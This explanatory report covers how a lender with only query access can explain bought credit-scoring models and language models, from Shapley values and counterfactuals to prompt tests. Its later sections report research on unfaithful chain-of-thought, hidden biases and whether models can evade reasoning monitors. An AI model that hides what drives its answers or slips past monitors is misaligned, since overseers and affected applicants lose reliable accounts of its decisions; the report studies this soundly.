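Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the amount to divide is the 37.5-point difference between the applicant's score of 70 and the average score of 32.5. The lender imagines learning the applicant's inputs one at a time and credits each input with the change it makes to the expected score.

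Write v(S) for the average score when the inputs in the set S have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do among past applicants. With nothing fixed, v is 32.5. It is 50 when only M is fixed at 1, 45 when only D is, and 70 when both are. R never changes it. How much credit M gets depends on whether it comes before or after D:

| Order | M adds | D adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, then D | 50 − 32.5 = 17.5 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 37.5 |
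| D, then M | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 32.5 = 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Average | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 |

The attributions are therefore 21.25 for M, 16.25 for D and 0 for R. For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. For M this gives 17.5/3 + 25/6 + 17.5/6 + 25/3 = 21.25, as in the table.

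Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used these values in a method they called SHAP. They proved that no other way of adding up contributions has all three properties they considered desirable. First, the attributions add up exactly to the output being explained (LIME's wide surrogate fails this, since it gives our applicant 62.5). Second, an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Third, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

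This result makes SHAP's attributions unique only once somebody has decided how to calculate v. Suppose that everybody who missed a payment had also recently moved house, and nobody else had. The lender could calculate v by averaging over the real people who share the values it has fixed. Learning that the applicant moved would then be as informative as learning that she missed a payment, and the attributions would be 10 for M, 17.5 for D and 10 for R, even though the model ignores R. Or the lender could fix some inputs and vary the others independently, which gives 21.25, 16.25 and 0 again. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call these the observational and interventional versions and describe both as natural and common. The interventional version is better for a buyer that wants to know what the vendor's formula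 responds to, but like partial dependence, it queries the model about people who don't exist.

Shapley values are also easy to misread as the effect of changing one feature. The missed payment has an attribution of 21.25, but without it the applicant's score would fall by 50. The attribution is smaller because it compares her with an average applicant, who has a 50% chance of a missed payment, and because M and D share the credit for the extra 30 points they add in combination.

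The cost grows quickly. For each of the million or so combinations of twenty inputs, the lender has to average over other applicants. With 100 of them, a full calculation for one score would take over 100 million queries. Lundberg and Lee's answer for buyers without the weights is Kernel SHAP, which samples the combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. A combination that fixes k of the n inputs gets the weight

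(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k inputs from n. With these weights the coefficients come out as Shapley values, or as estimates of them if the lender samples only some combinations. With twenty inputs, a combination that fixes one input, or all but one, gets nearly 50,000 times the weight of a combination that fixes ten. LIME instead gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly everything about the applicant. The difference affects the results, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found when it compared the two weightings on effects that are not simply additive.

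In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than sampling the orders directly to reach the same accuracy. It can still need many queries. They used 50,000 samples to explain how a network classified images of handwritten digits.

They also asked people to divide the credit in small puzzles, and the answers matched SHAP much more closely than LIME. In one puzzle, a sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough but only 2 with both. The agreement with SHAP suggests that people find its way of dividing credit natural, which is useful for communication, but a buyer may still need the answer to a different question.

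### Why gradient methods are usually closed to the buyer

Many methods for explaining neural networks avoid this computation by using gradients. The software works backwards from the output through the network's layers and calculates, in one pass, how a small change in each input would affect the output. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP combines Shapley values for the small components of a network in a similar backward pass. Both methods need the network's weights and intermediate results, which a buyer with only query access doesn't have.

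The buyer can try to estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly, one at a time, and resubmitting the record. Including the original, this takes 21 queries for twenty inputs, but 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Even for the lender, this often would not work. If the vendor rounds its scores, a small change in an input may not change the score shown. In a model made of decision trees, the score stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so there is no useful gradient to estimate. A yes-or-no input like M cannot change by a small amount.

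A vendor can compute gradients itself and send the buyer the resulting explanations. The buyer then has to trust them, as it does the vendor's other documents.

### Anchors

Two years after LIME, the same researchers described a serious problem with it. A reader cannot tell how far from the original case the explanation still applies. If LIME reports that "not" made the sentence "This movie is not bad" more positive, a reader may expect the same of "not" in "not good", and be wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed to report a rule instead. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, that is enough to fix the model's decision almost regardless of the other inputs. Formally, a rule A is an anchor for record x if

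P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered copy of x and f now stands for the decision, not the score. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ, the required precision, at 0.95.

The refused applicant's anchor is "missed payment and high debt", which always leads to a refusal and covers 25% of applicants. Neither condition is an anchor on its own, because half of the people who meet one don't meet the other, and the lender accepts them. An applicant with neither problem has two equally good anchors, "no missed payment" and "no high debt". Each guarantees acceptance and covers half the population, so the software would have to pick one.

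In a larger model, the software has to search for the rule. It starts with an empty rule that applies to everybody, adds one condition at a time, and sends the vendor random records that satisfy each candidate rule. It sends more records where it is still unclear which candidates are best. At each stage it keeps the ten most precise candidates, and it stops once there is high confidence that some of them reach τ. Of those, it reports the rule with the widest coverage.

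The number of queries therefore depends on the case. By a rough calculation, if a rule always gives the same decision, 59 matching results are enough to establish with 95% confidence that its precision is at least 0.95. If its true precision is 0.96, an ordinary statistical test needs about 1,000 results. The search also has to test many candidate rules. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The limitations listed in Alan Turing Institute guidance include extensive sampling and the need to divide continuous inputs into bands. An anchor for a loan decision might therefore include "income below £25,000" only because someone set a band boundary there.

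Anchors did well in a test of whether users could predict a model's decisions from explanations of its outputs. The researchers simulated users on three tables of data, including loans from Lending Club. Users who applied each anchor wherever its conditions held predicted correctly 93% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the data and the model. Those who applied LIME's linear explanations to every case were right only 66% to 81% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, whose explanations are only meant to hold for cases close to the one being explained, but the researchers' point was that real users have no clear way to know which cases are close enough.

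This precision limits coverage. A single anchor applied to between 1% and 29% of cases on average, and near a decision boundary the rules can become so specific that they hardly explain anything. One model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction listed nine of his twelve recorded attributes, including race, sex and country. A reader can learn from this that the prediction was close and that almost any change could reverse it, but not much else.

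### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without learning how the model works.

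To find one, the software looks for a record x′ that gets the desired output y′ and is as close as possible to the real record x. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the output is near enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each input, divided by that input's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation). The division puts pounds and years on a comparable scale, and a sum of absolute changes tends to favour records that differ in only a few inputs. They used an optimiser that needs gradients, so a buyer with query access has to search by trial. For a model with twenty inputs, trying ten values of each input separately takes 200 queries. Trying every pair of inputs takes 19,000.

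The refused applicant has two counterfactuals of the same size, so the distance formula gives no reason to prefer one. She would score 20 without the missed payment and 30 without the high debt, and either score would get her accepted. Both explanations are true, and a lender that reports only one chooses which she hears. She would probably prefer to hear about the debt, because she can pay it off but cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this sort of reason.

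The distance formula can greatly affect the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search changed the earlier grades a lot and the exam score very little, because grades have a smaller range. One student's suggested grade average was −1.6. With the researchers' preferred distance, the search changed the exam score instead of the grades.

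For the Black students in the examples, the search also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, our applicant's debt counterfactual is no evidence that her missed payment was irrelevant.

### What the lender can promise the applicant

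The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that if her debt had been low and everything else the same, she would have scored 30 and received the loan. Telling her that she will get a loan if she pays off the debt is a prediction, and it could be wrong for several reasons.

When she changes one input, others may change too. If she takes a better-paid job to clear the debt, her years in the current job reset to zero, and a model with more inputs than the one in the example might count that against her. A counterfactual also describes only how the model responds, and the model could be wrong about the effect of debt. A change that lowers her score may therefore not make her safer to lend to, though she may assume it does.

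Then there are vendor updates. Suppose that while she is paying off the debt, the vendor changes its formula to

f = 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD

She comes back with a missed payment but no high debt, and scores 40. The lender refuses her again, although she did what it suggested. The lender might not have noticed the update, because it changed scores only for applicants like her, with a missed payment but no high debt. Applicants with both problems still score 70, and those with no missed payment score as before.

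Wachter and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest two remedies. An organisation can keep using the old model for people who have already received a decision, or it can agree by contract to give them the outcome they want if they meet the stated terms within a set period. A lender that buys its score can keep using the old model only if the vendor agrees to keep it running. It can offer the contract without the vendor, but it then has to lend to someone the current model scores at 40.

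Wachter and colleagues note that an organisation must either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a record of the model as it was then. A buyer without a copy of the model can't keep such a record, so it should run the counterfactual queries on the day of the decision and store the results with the date and, if the vendor discloses it, the version number. If it waits until an applicant complains, the vendor may have updated the model, and the buyer may explain a version that did not make the decision.

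### Different explanations for different people

A validator needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) therefore associate global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with individual customers. A validator may still use local explanations to investigate a strange score or find out why a group of applicants does worse than expected.

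A case handler with one file has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. An attribution helps her decide which facts to check first, and an anchor shows which ones she can safely ignore. If she suspects that the missed payment is a bank's mistake, she can correct the record and resubmit it without using either method, and one query will return the score of 20.

The applicant wants to know what went wrong and what she can do about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit laypeople better than a technical explanation. They also quote an example from insurance regulation in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. Similarly, the lender could tell our applicant that her missed payment accounted for 57% of the gap between her score and the average, and her debt for 43%. These figures are accurate, but she could easily conclude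 that clearing her debt would not have been enough, although it would have got her the loan. If she wants to contest the decision, she needs to know about both inputs, because her file could be wrong about either.

Reading many of the case handler's explanations may not give a validator a global picture, because they may cover only some kinds of case. If the lender explains only its refusals, every explanation in the example will be the same, with 21.25 points for the missed payment and 16.25 for the debt. Even a thousand of them would not show that a missed payment adds only 20 points for somebody without high debt.

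Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper includes a procedure for picking a small set of explanations to read that together mention as many of the important inputs as possible. In their experiments, this set helped people choose the better of two models more often than a random selection did. It would not solve the problem here, because any single applicant's LIME explanation, with a narrow neighbourhood, already mentions both M and D. The procedure would count that one explanation as complete coverage and could miss the interaction.

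For anchors, the corresponding procedure picks the rules that together apply to the most cases. In the example, three rules describe every decision, though not the scores: "no missed payment" and "no high debt" each lead to acceptance, and having both problems leads to refusal. Real models are harder to cover with a few rules. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, a randomly chosen explanation covered 4.8% of cases on average, and ten well-chosen explanations together covered about half.

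## What can be explained when the product is a language model?

All the methods so far divide an output among named inputs, such as income and missed payments. Generative systems, now more than half of the AI systems that UK financial firms report, often have no such inputs. Suppose the lender also buys access to a language model that reads an applicant's whole file (application form, credit report and covering letter). The model writes the case handler a paragraph of advice that ends in "approve" or "refer". Files marked "refer" go to a senior underwriter. In one case the advice ends in "refer", and the case handler wants to know why.

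### Why the earlier methods fit badly

Permutation importance and partial dependence do not work on letters, because letters have no columns. The lender could shuffle missed payments among its applicants because every record had an entry for them, but the twelfth sentence of one letter does not correspond to the twelfth sentence of another. LIME and Shapley values can still treat each sentence as present or absent, but a letter of 40 sentences has about 1.1 trillion combinations, compared with about a million for a model with twenty inputs.

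The output is also a problem, because the lender can't subtract one paragraph of advice from another as it can with scores. It has to reduce each paragraph to a feature it can count, such as whether the paragraph ends in "refer" or warns about debt, and any explanation then covers only that feature.

The same file can also get different advice on different runs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities it has just computed. A buyer who could see those probabilities would have some idea how close the model came to giving the opposite advice, but vendors may withhold them. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models listed token probabilities as unsupported, along with temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. According to the Bank of England's minutes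 for June 2026, a workshop of the UK's AI Consortium named variable outputs and limited transparency from third-party providers as recurring problems with generative AI.

### Removing part of a prompt

With query access, the lender can still run experiments. One sentence in the applicant's letter reads, "I missed one loan payment in March while I was in hospital." The case handler deletes only this sentence and resubmits the file. If the advice changes, the deletion may be the cause, or the model may have given a different answer even if the file had stayed the same.

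To tell these apart, she submits each version 50 times, starting a new session for every run. She also tests a version without the sentence in which the applicant thanks the lender for its time, which should make no difference. These are invented results:

| Version of the file | Runs that end in "refer" | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 of 50 (68%) | |
| Without the missed payment | 19 of 50 (38%) | −30 points |
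| Without the thanks | 36 of 50 (72%) | +4 points |

If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error for the missed payment is 9.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so deleting the sentence reduces referrals by between 11 and 49 points. The effect is real, but she knows its size only roughly. For the thanks, the interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 22, which is consistent with no effect.

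A single run of each version would have been nearly useless. If the true rates are 68% and 38%, the two runs would give the same advice 46% of the time. Another 12% of the time, the original would get "approve" and the shortened file "refer", and she would conclude that admitting to a missed payment helps.

Small effects need many more runs, about 770 of each version to measure a difference to within 5 points. If she tested all 40 sentences this way and none of them mattered, about two would still appear to matter by chance, so she should repeat the test on any sentence that stands out. She should also alternate the versions and finish on the same day, in case the vendor changes the model partway through.

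Even a precise result can be misread. If the missed payment also appears in the credit report, deleting it from the letter removes only the applicant's account of it. Referrals might then rise, because the model's input now includes a missed payment with no explanation. If the letter mentions the payment twice, deleting either mention alone might change nothing, even though deleting both would. Replacing the sentence with "I have never missed a loan payment" and changing the credit report to match tests the effect of the missed payment itself. This takes more work, and it can produce a file as unrealistic as the impossible applicants that partial dependence creates.

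### Matched prompts

The deletion test explains the advice on one file. To learn how the model treats a fact in general, the lender can submit many files, each in two versions that differ only in that fact. One run of each version is enough, because random changes should cancel out across files. If the fact is irrelevant, about as many files should flip from "refer" to "approve" as from "approve" to "refer". McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would likely produce. Suppose that out of 2,500 files, 200 get "approve" only with the fact and 150 only without it. The net effect is 2 percentage points, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

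Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this procedure and tested it on seven language models. For one task, they had a language model read 30 of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, suggest facts that might affect a decision, and write paired versions with and without each fact. They were looking for facts that changed decisions without appearing as reasons, so they discarded any fact cited in the tested model's written reasoning in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

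Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often when they suggested proficient English, and 4.4 points more often when they had a formal tone. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often than members of majority ones, but religion was cited in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable concern in the reasoning for the refusal, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the reasoning for the approval. A case handler who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

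To test whether the method could find such preferences, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain facts without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. A bigger concern is that the language model that wrote the paired versions may have changed more than the intended fact. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate facts for reasons like this, and some flawed pairs may have passed. The method also can't find a preference that neither a person nor a model proposed testing. All seven models date from 2025, so the version a lender buys may not have the same preferences, but the lender could run the same test on its own files.

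### Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest thing the case handler can do is ask the model, "Why did you recommend referral?" The reply will be fluent and specific, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text. This self-explanation is direct evidence only of what the model writes when asked for reasons. She still has to test whether those reasons match what drove the advice.

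Many current models generate a reasoning trace, a long passage of intermediate steps often called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are part of the input when the model produces its answer, so they can influence it in a way that a later self-explanation cannot. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes these "internal reasoning tokens" as helping a model to plan and inspect alternatives.

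Buyers of closed models rarely see the trace itself. Anthropic tells customers that the visible text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary by default. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *extended thinking*, a different model from the one the customer queried writes the summary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that its hosted models will not offer the raw text "for the time being". A summary is some evidence of what the trace contained, but if it does not mention the missed payment, the case handler can't tell whether the model left it out of the reasoning or the summariser dropped it.

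Self-explanations do carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation of one answer helps somebody predict the next one. They turned seven tables of data, on subjects such as heart disease and income, into short written descriptions with a yes-or-no question. Eighteen models answered and explained their answers. A panel of five models, some of them also among the eighteen, then predicted how each would answer about a similar case, one that differed in at most two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

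(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 10/30, or about 33%. The eighteen models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the shortfall comes from random variation in the models' answers, which nobody can predict perfectly. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have scored 78%, while the explanations scored 36%.

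Mayne and colleagues also replaced the models' explanations with ones written by a model from another family for the same answers. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 36% and the borrowed ones 32%. The gap was between 2 and 4 points in every family they tested. They take this gap as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but most of the benefit seems to come from plausible reasons that any capable model could give for the same answer.

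Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma about a driverless car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

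The case handler can get a self-explanation she can test by asking the model for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the file that would turn "refer" into "approve". She then makes the change and resubmits the file several times. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same check to ten models, and counts a suggested edit as faithful only if it reverses the model's own answer. However, Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do this unreliably, proposing edits that are larger than necessary or too small.

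### Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

In most tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, the tester changes something that affects the answer, confirms that the answer changed, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the change. For example, the case handler could add a note to an approved file saying that the branch manager would refer this applicant. If the advice changes to "refer" and the reasons discuss only the applicant's debts, the explanation has left out the note that changed the advice.

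Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the features. The test design is still used, although those models are long obsolete.

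In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and tested whether reasoning models mentioned the hints they used. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not evidence of a more complete one.

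*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these results and repeats the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For example, one hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another was that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

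The share of hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a DeepSeek model. It also depended on the kind of hint. The share was 79% for hints from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% for the claim about an earlier answer. Model size made little difference.

These percentages vary with the test and with the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model or a looser definition of acknowledgment could account for the gap. On the same 10,276 responses, the main judge found an overall rate of 69.7%, while a combination of keyword matching and three other judges found 82.6%. For the professor hint alone, the two methods gave 54% and 97%. A buyer can reasonably conclude that written reasoning often omits something that mattered, but can't treat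 any one figure as a product's error rate.

Young also compared the trace with the final answer, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released with public weights, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, a buyer who sees only the final answer does not see the text most likely to mention the influence.

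The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), covers eleven models, most of them more recent. Buyers can reach six of these only through a vendor's interface, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dhoot and colleagues hid a wrong answer in a tag beside each of 60 science questions that the model could normally answer. They counted how often a model switched to the hidden answer without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint, to remove switches that would have happened by chance. All eleven models had a positive result, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. But Dhoot and colleagues do not state whether the traces they judged for closed models were complete or summarised. If OpenAI's interface gave them a summary, some of the 38 points may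 reflect what the summariser left out.

For a lender, text that influences the model's answer is more likely to come from a retrieved document than from the case handler's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) put identical text about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as an email search. When the text came from the tool, all 15 models tested more often followed the preference with no decision to do so appearing in their reasoning. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points.

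Gema and colleagues then tried to fix this by instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The instruction narrowed the difference in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed the difference mostly because the reasoning disclosed less about the user's message. They also had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, try to tell the tailored answers from the rest. Given one of each, it ranked the tailored answer higher between 71% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the written reasoning had raised those figures by less than 2 percentage points.

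### When a task needs the reasoning

All of these hints are easy to use. A model can follow a professor's opinion or a hidden letter C without writing anything down, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this changes when a hint is hard to use. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so if following a hint takes more than that, it has to write out intermediate steps, which a reader can see.

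Dhoot and colleagues tested this with coded hints. One hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is option C. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following such a hint without showing the calculation fell close to chance. GPT-5.5 dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the coded hints fairly often, but its reasoning almost always showed the decoding. The largest remaining figure was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different kind of code.

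The result is encouraging for now, but the experiment can't show why a model ignores a coded hint. The model may be unable to decode the hint without writing out the steps, or writing them out may make it less likely to follow the hint. Models also differ in which tasks they need written steps for. Most of the models needed them to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often showed the decoding even when they didn't need to, so further training could remove this behavior. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become less monitorable.

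This suggests that the lender can trust some parts of the reasoning more than others. If the advice depends on an affordability calculation over twelve months of bank statements, the model probably needs the written steps to reach its answer, and the case handler can check the arithmetic. The same steps are poor evidence that the applicant's religion or writing style had no effect, because a model can respond to either without any written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues make the similar point that reasoning can be necessary to reach an answer and still leave out some of the information behind it.

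### Checking citations

A citation points to a document outside the model, so the buyer can check it without knowing how the model works. Suppose the advice states that the applicant's debts exceed the lender's limit of 40% of income, and cites section 4 of the lending policy. The case handler needs to open the policy and check that section 4 exists, that it sets the limit at 40%, and that the limit applies to this type of loan. She should also read the surrounding text, since an exception for applicants with savings might come two paragraphs later.

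If the lender checks a random sample of 100 citations and finds that eight do not support the claims attached to them, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. Another language model could check the citations faster, but it would also make mistakes, so somebody would have to check a sample of its results.

A correct citation is good evidence that the document supports the claim, but much weaker evidence that the model used the document, because the model could have produced the claim from its training and attached a suitable source. To test this, the lender can change the limit to 50% in a copy of the policy and submit the file again with that copy. If the advice still gives 40%, the model did not take the figure from the supplied document, and its advice could be wrong when the lender changes its policy.

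A correct citation also does not show that the recommendation follows from the claim. The applicant's debts may exceed the limit, but approving a loan that pays them off might still be the right response.

### Why attribution graphs are out of reach

Researchers can also look for explanations inside the model. An attribution graph maps how parts of a model influenced one another in producing a single output. To build one, researchers typically replace some of the model's components with a substitute whose parts are easier to label, such as a part that becomes active when the text concerns illness. They then run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active part contributed to later parts and to the next token. A graph for the refused file might show whether the sentence about the hospital led to "refer" through parts connected with illness or with debt.

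Like the gradient methods, this requires weights and intermediate values that vendors of closed models don't give their customers, so only the vendor can build the graph for a closed model. If the vendor reports that the missed payment drove the advice, the lender can at least delete the sentence about it, run the file another 50 times and see whether referrals fall. A buyer that runs a model with public weights could try to build the graph itself, given specialist staff and a good deal of computing power. It would still have to check how well the substitute matches the original, since the substitute is a kind of surrogate model.

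## How much depends on who chooses the explanation method?

Suppose the vendor offers to send an explanation with every score, so the lender no longer has to run its own queries. For the refused applicant, the explanation attributes 21.25 points to the missed payment and 16.25 to the high debt. The vendor chose to use Shapley values, picked the applicants to compare her with and set the number of samples, and other reasonable choices would have produced different numbers.

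Two explanations of the same score can differ because the software drew different random samples, or because somebody chose a different method, setting or comparison group. Running more queries reduces the sampling error but doesn't determine which method to use. Explanations can also differ sharply between two applicants with almost identical records.

### Random samples and small changes

Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to deal with. One way to estimate a Shapley value is to pick a random past applicant and a random order of the inputs. The software then replaces the past applicant's values with the refused applicant's, one at a time in that order, and records how much each replacement changes the score. A single draw for the missed payment gives 0, 20 or 50 points, and the average of many draws approaches 21.25. If the lender made only 25 separate draws for each input,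 it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of ranking the debt above the missed payment, but with 1,000 draws the chance is negligible. A lender that gets a single result from the vendor cannot repeat the run, so it has to ask for the number of samples and a margin of error.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, studied what happens when the record changes slightly. Write e(x) for the list of attributions for record x. Their measure of instability is

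L(x) = the largest value, over records x′ close to x, of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. A high value means that a tiny change in the record can change the explanation a great deal. No single value counts as acceptable, so they used the measure to compare methods.

Researchers trained random forests on standard tabular datasets, explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP, and searched for the small change to each record that altered the explanation most. They also tested gradient methods on images. In one case, they made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. The network's probability for the right breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked remarkably different. They concluded that most of the methods were not robust, and that methods that only query the model were less stable than gradient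 methods. Buyers can usually run only these less stable query methods.

The study searches for worst cases, so it does not show how often an ordinary applicant would get an unstable explanation. Some of the measured instability may also be LIME's sampling error, because dividing a small random difference by a very small distance makes the difference look large. The paper describes no step to separate this error from the rest of the instability.

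A sudden change in an explanation is not always a fault. Suppose the vendor's model counts debts above £20,000 as high. An applicant with a missed payment and debts of £20,001 scores 70, and the explanation attributes 21.25 points to the missed payment. With debts of £19,999 she scores 30, and the missed payment accounts for 13.75 points, so the explanation changes suddenly because the score does. The lender should worry more if the explanation changes and the score hardly moves, which it can test by changing her income by a few pounds and running the explanation again.

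### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. They mostly didn't count it as disagreement when methods gave an input numbers of different sizes, because 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable.

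Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Here are two invented explanations of one default-risk score, where a plus sign means that the input raised it:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing debts (+) | Recent credit applications (+) |
| 2 | Recent credit applications (+) | Existing debts (+) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Years in current job (−) |

The two lists share two of their three inputs, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. The signs of the shared inputs match, so "sign agreement" is also 2/3. No input has the same position in both lists, so "rank agreement" is 0. "Signed rank agreement" is also 0, because it requires the same position and sign. The other two measures compare how the explanations order any set of inputs the user cares about. One uses a standard rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs that both explanations put in the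 same order.

The researchers applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to several kinds of model. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of German loan applications with twenty inputs, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Sampling error can explain little of this disagreement. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 combinations of the COMPAS inputs and gave LIME enough samples that adding more hardly changed its results.

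Some of the agreement scores can mislead unless they are compared with chance. Any two lists of the top five of seven inputs must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 60%, and two random lists would average 71%. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 10%, but this is a strict measure because it requires exact matches of position among about 44 words, and random lists would score about 2%. Agreement also varied by setting. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

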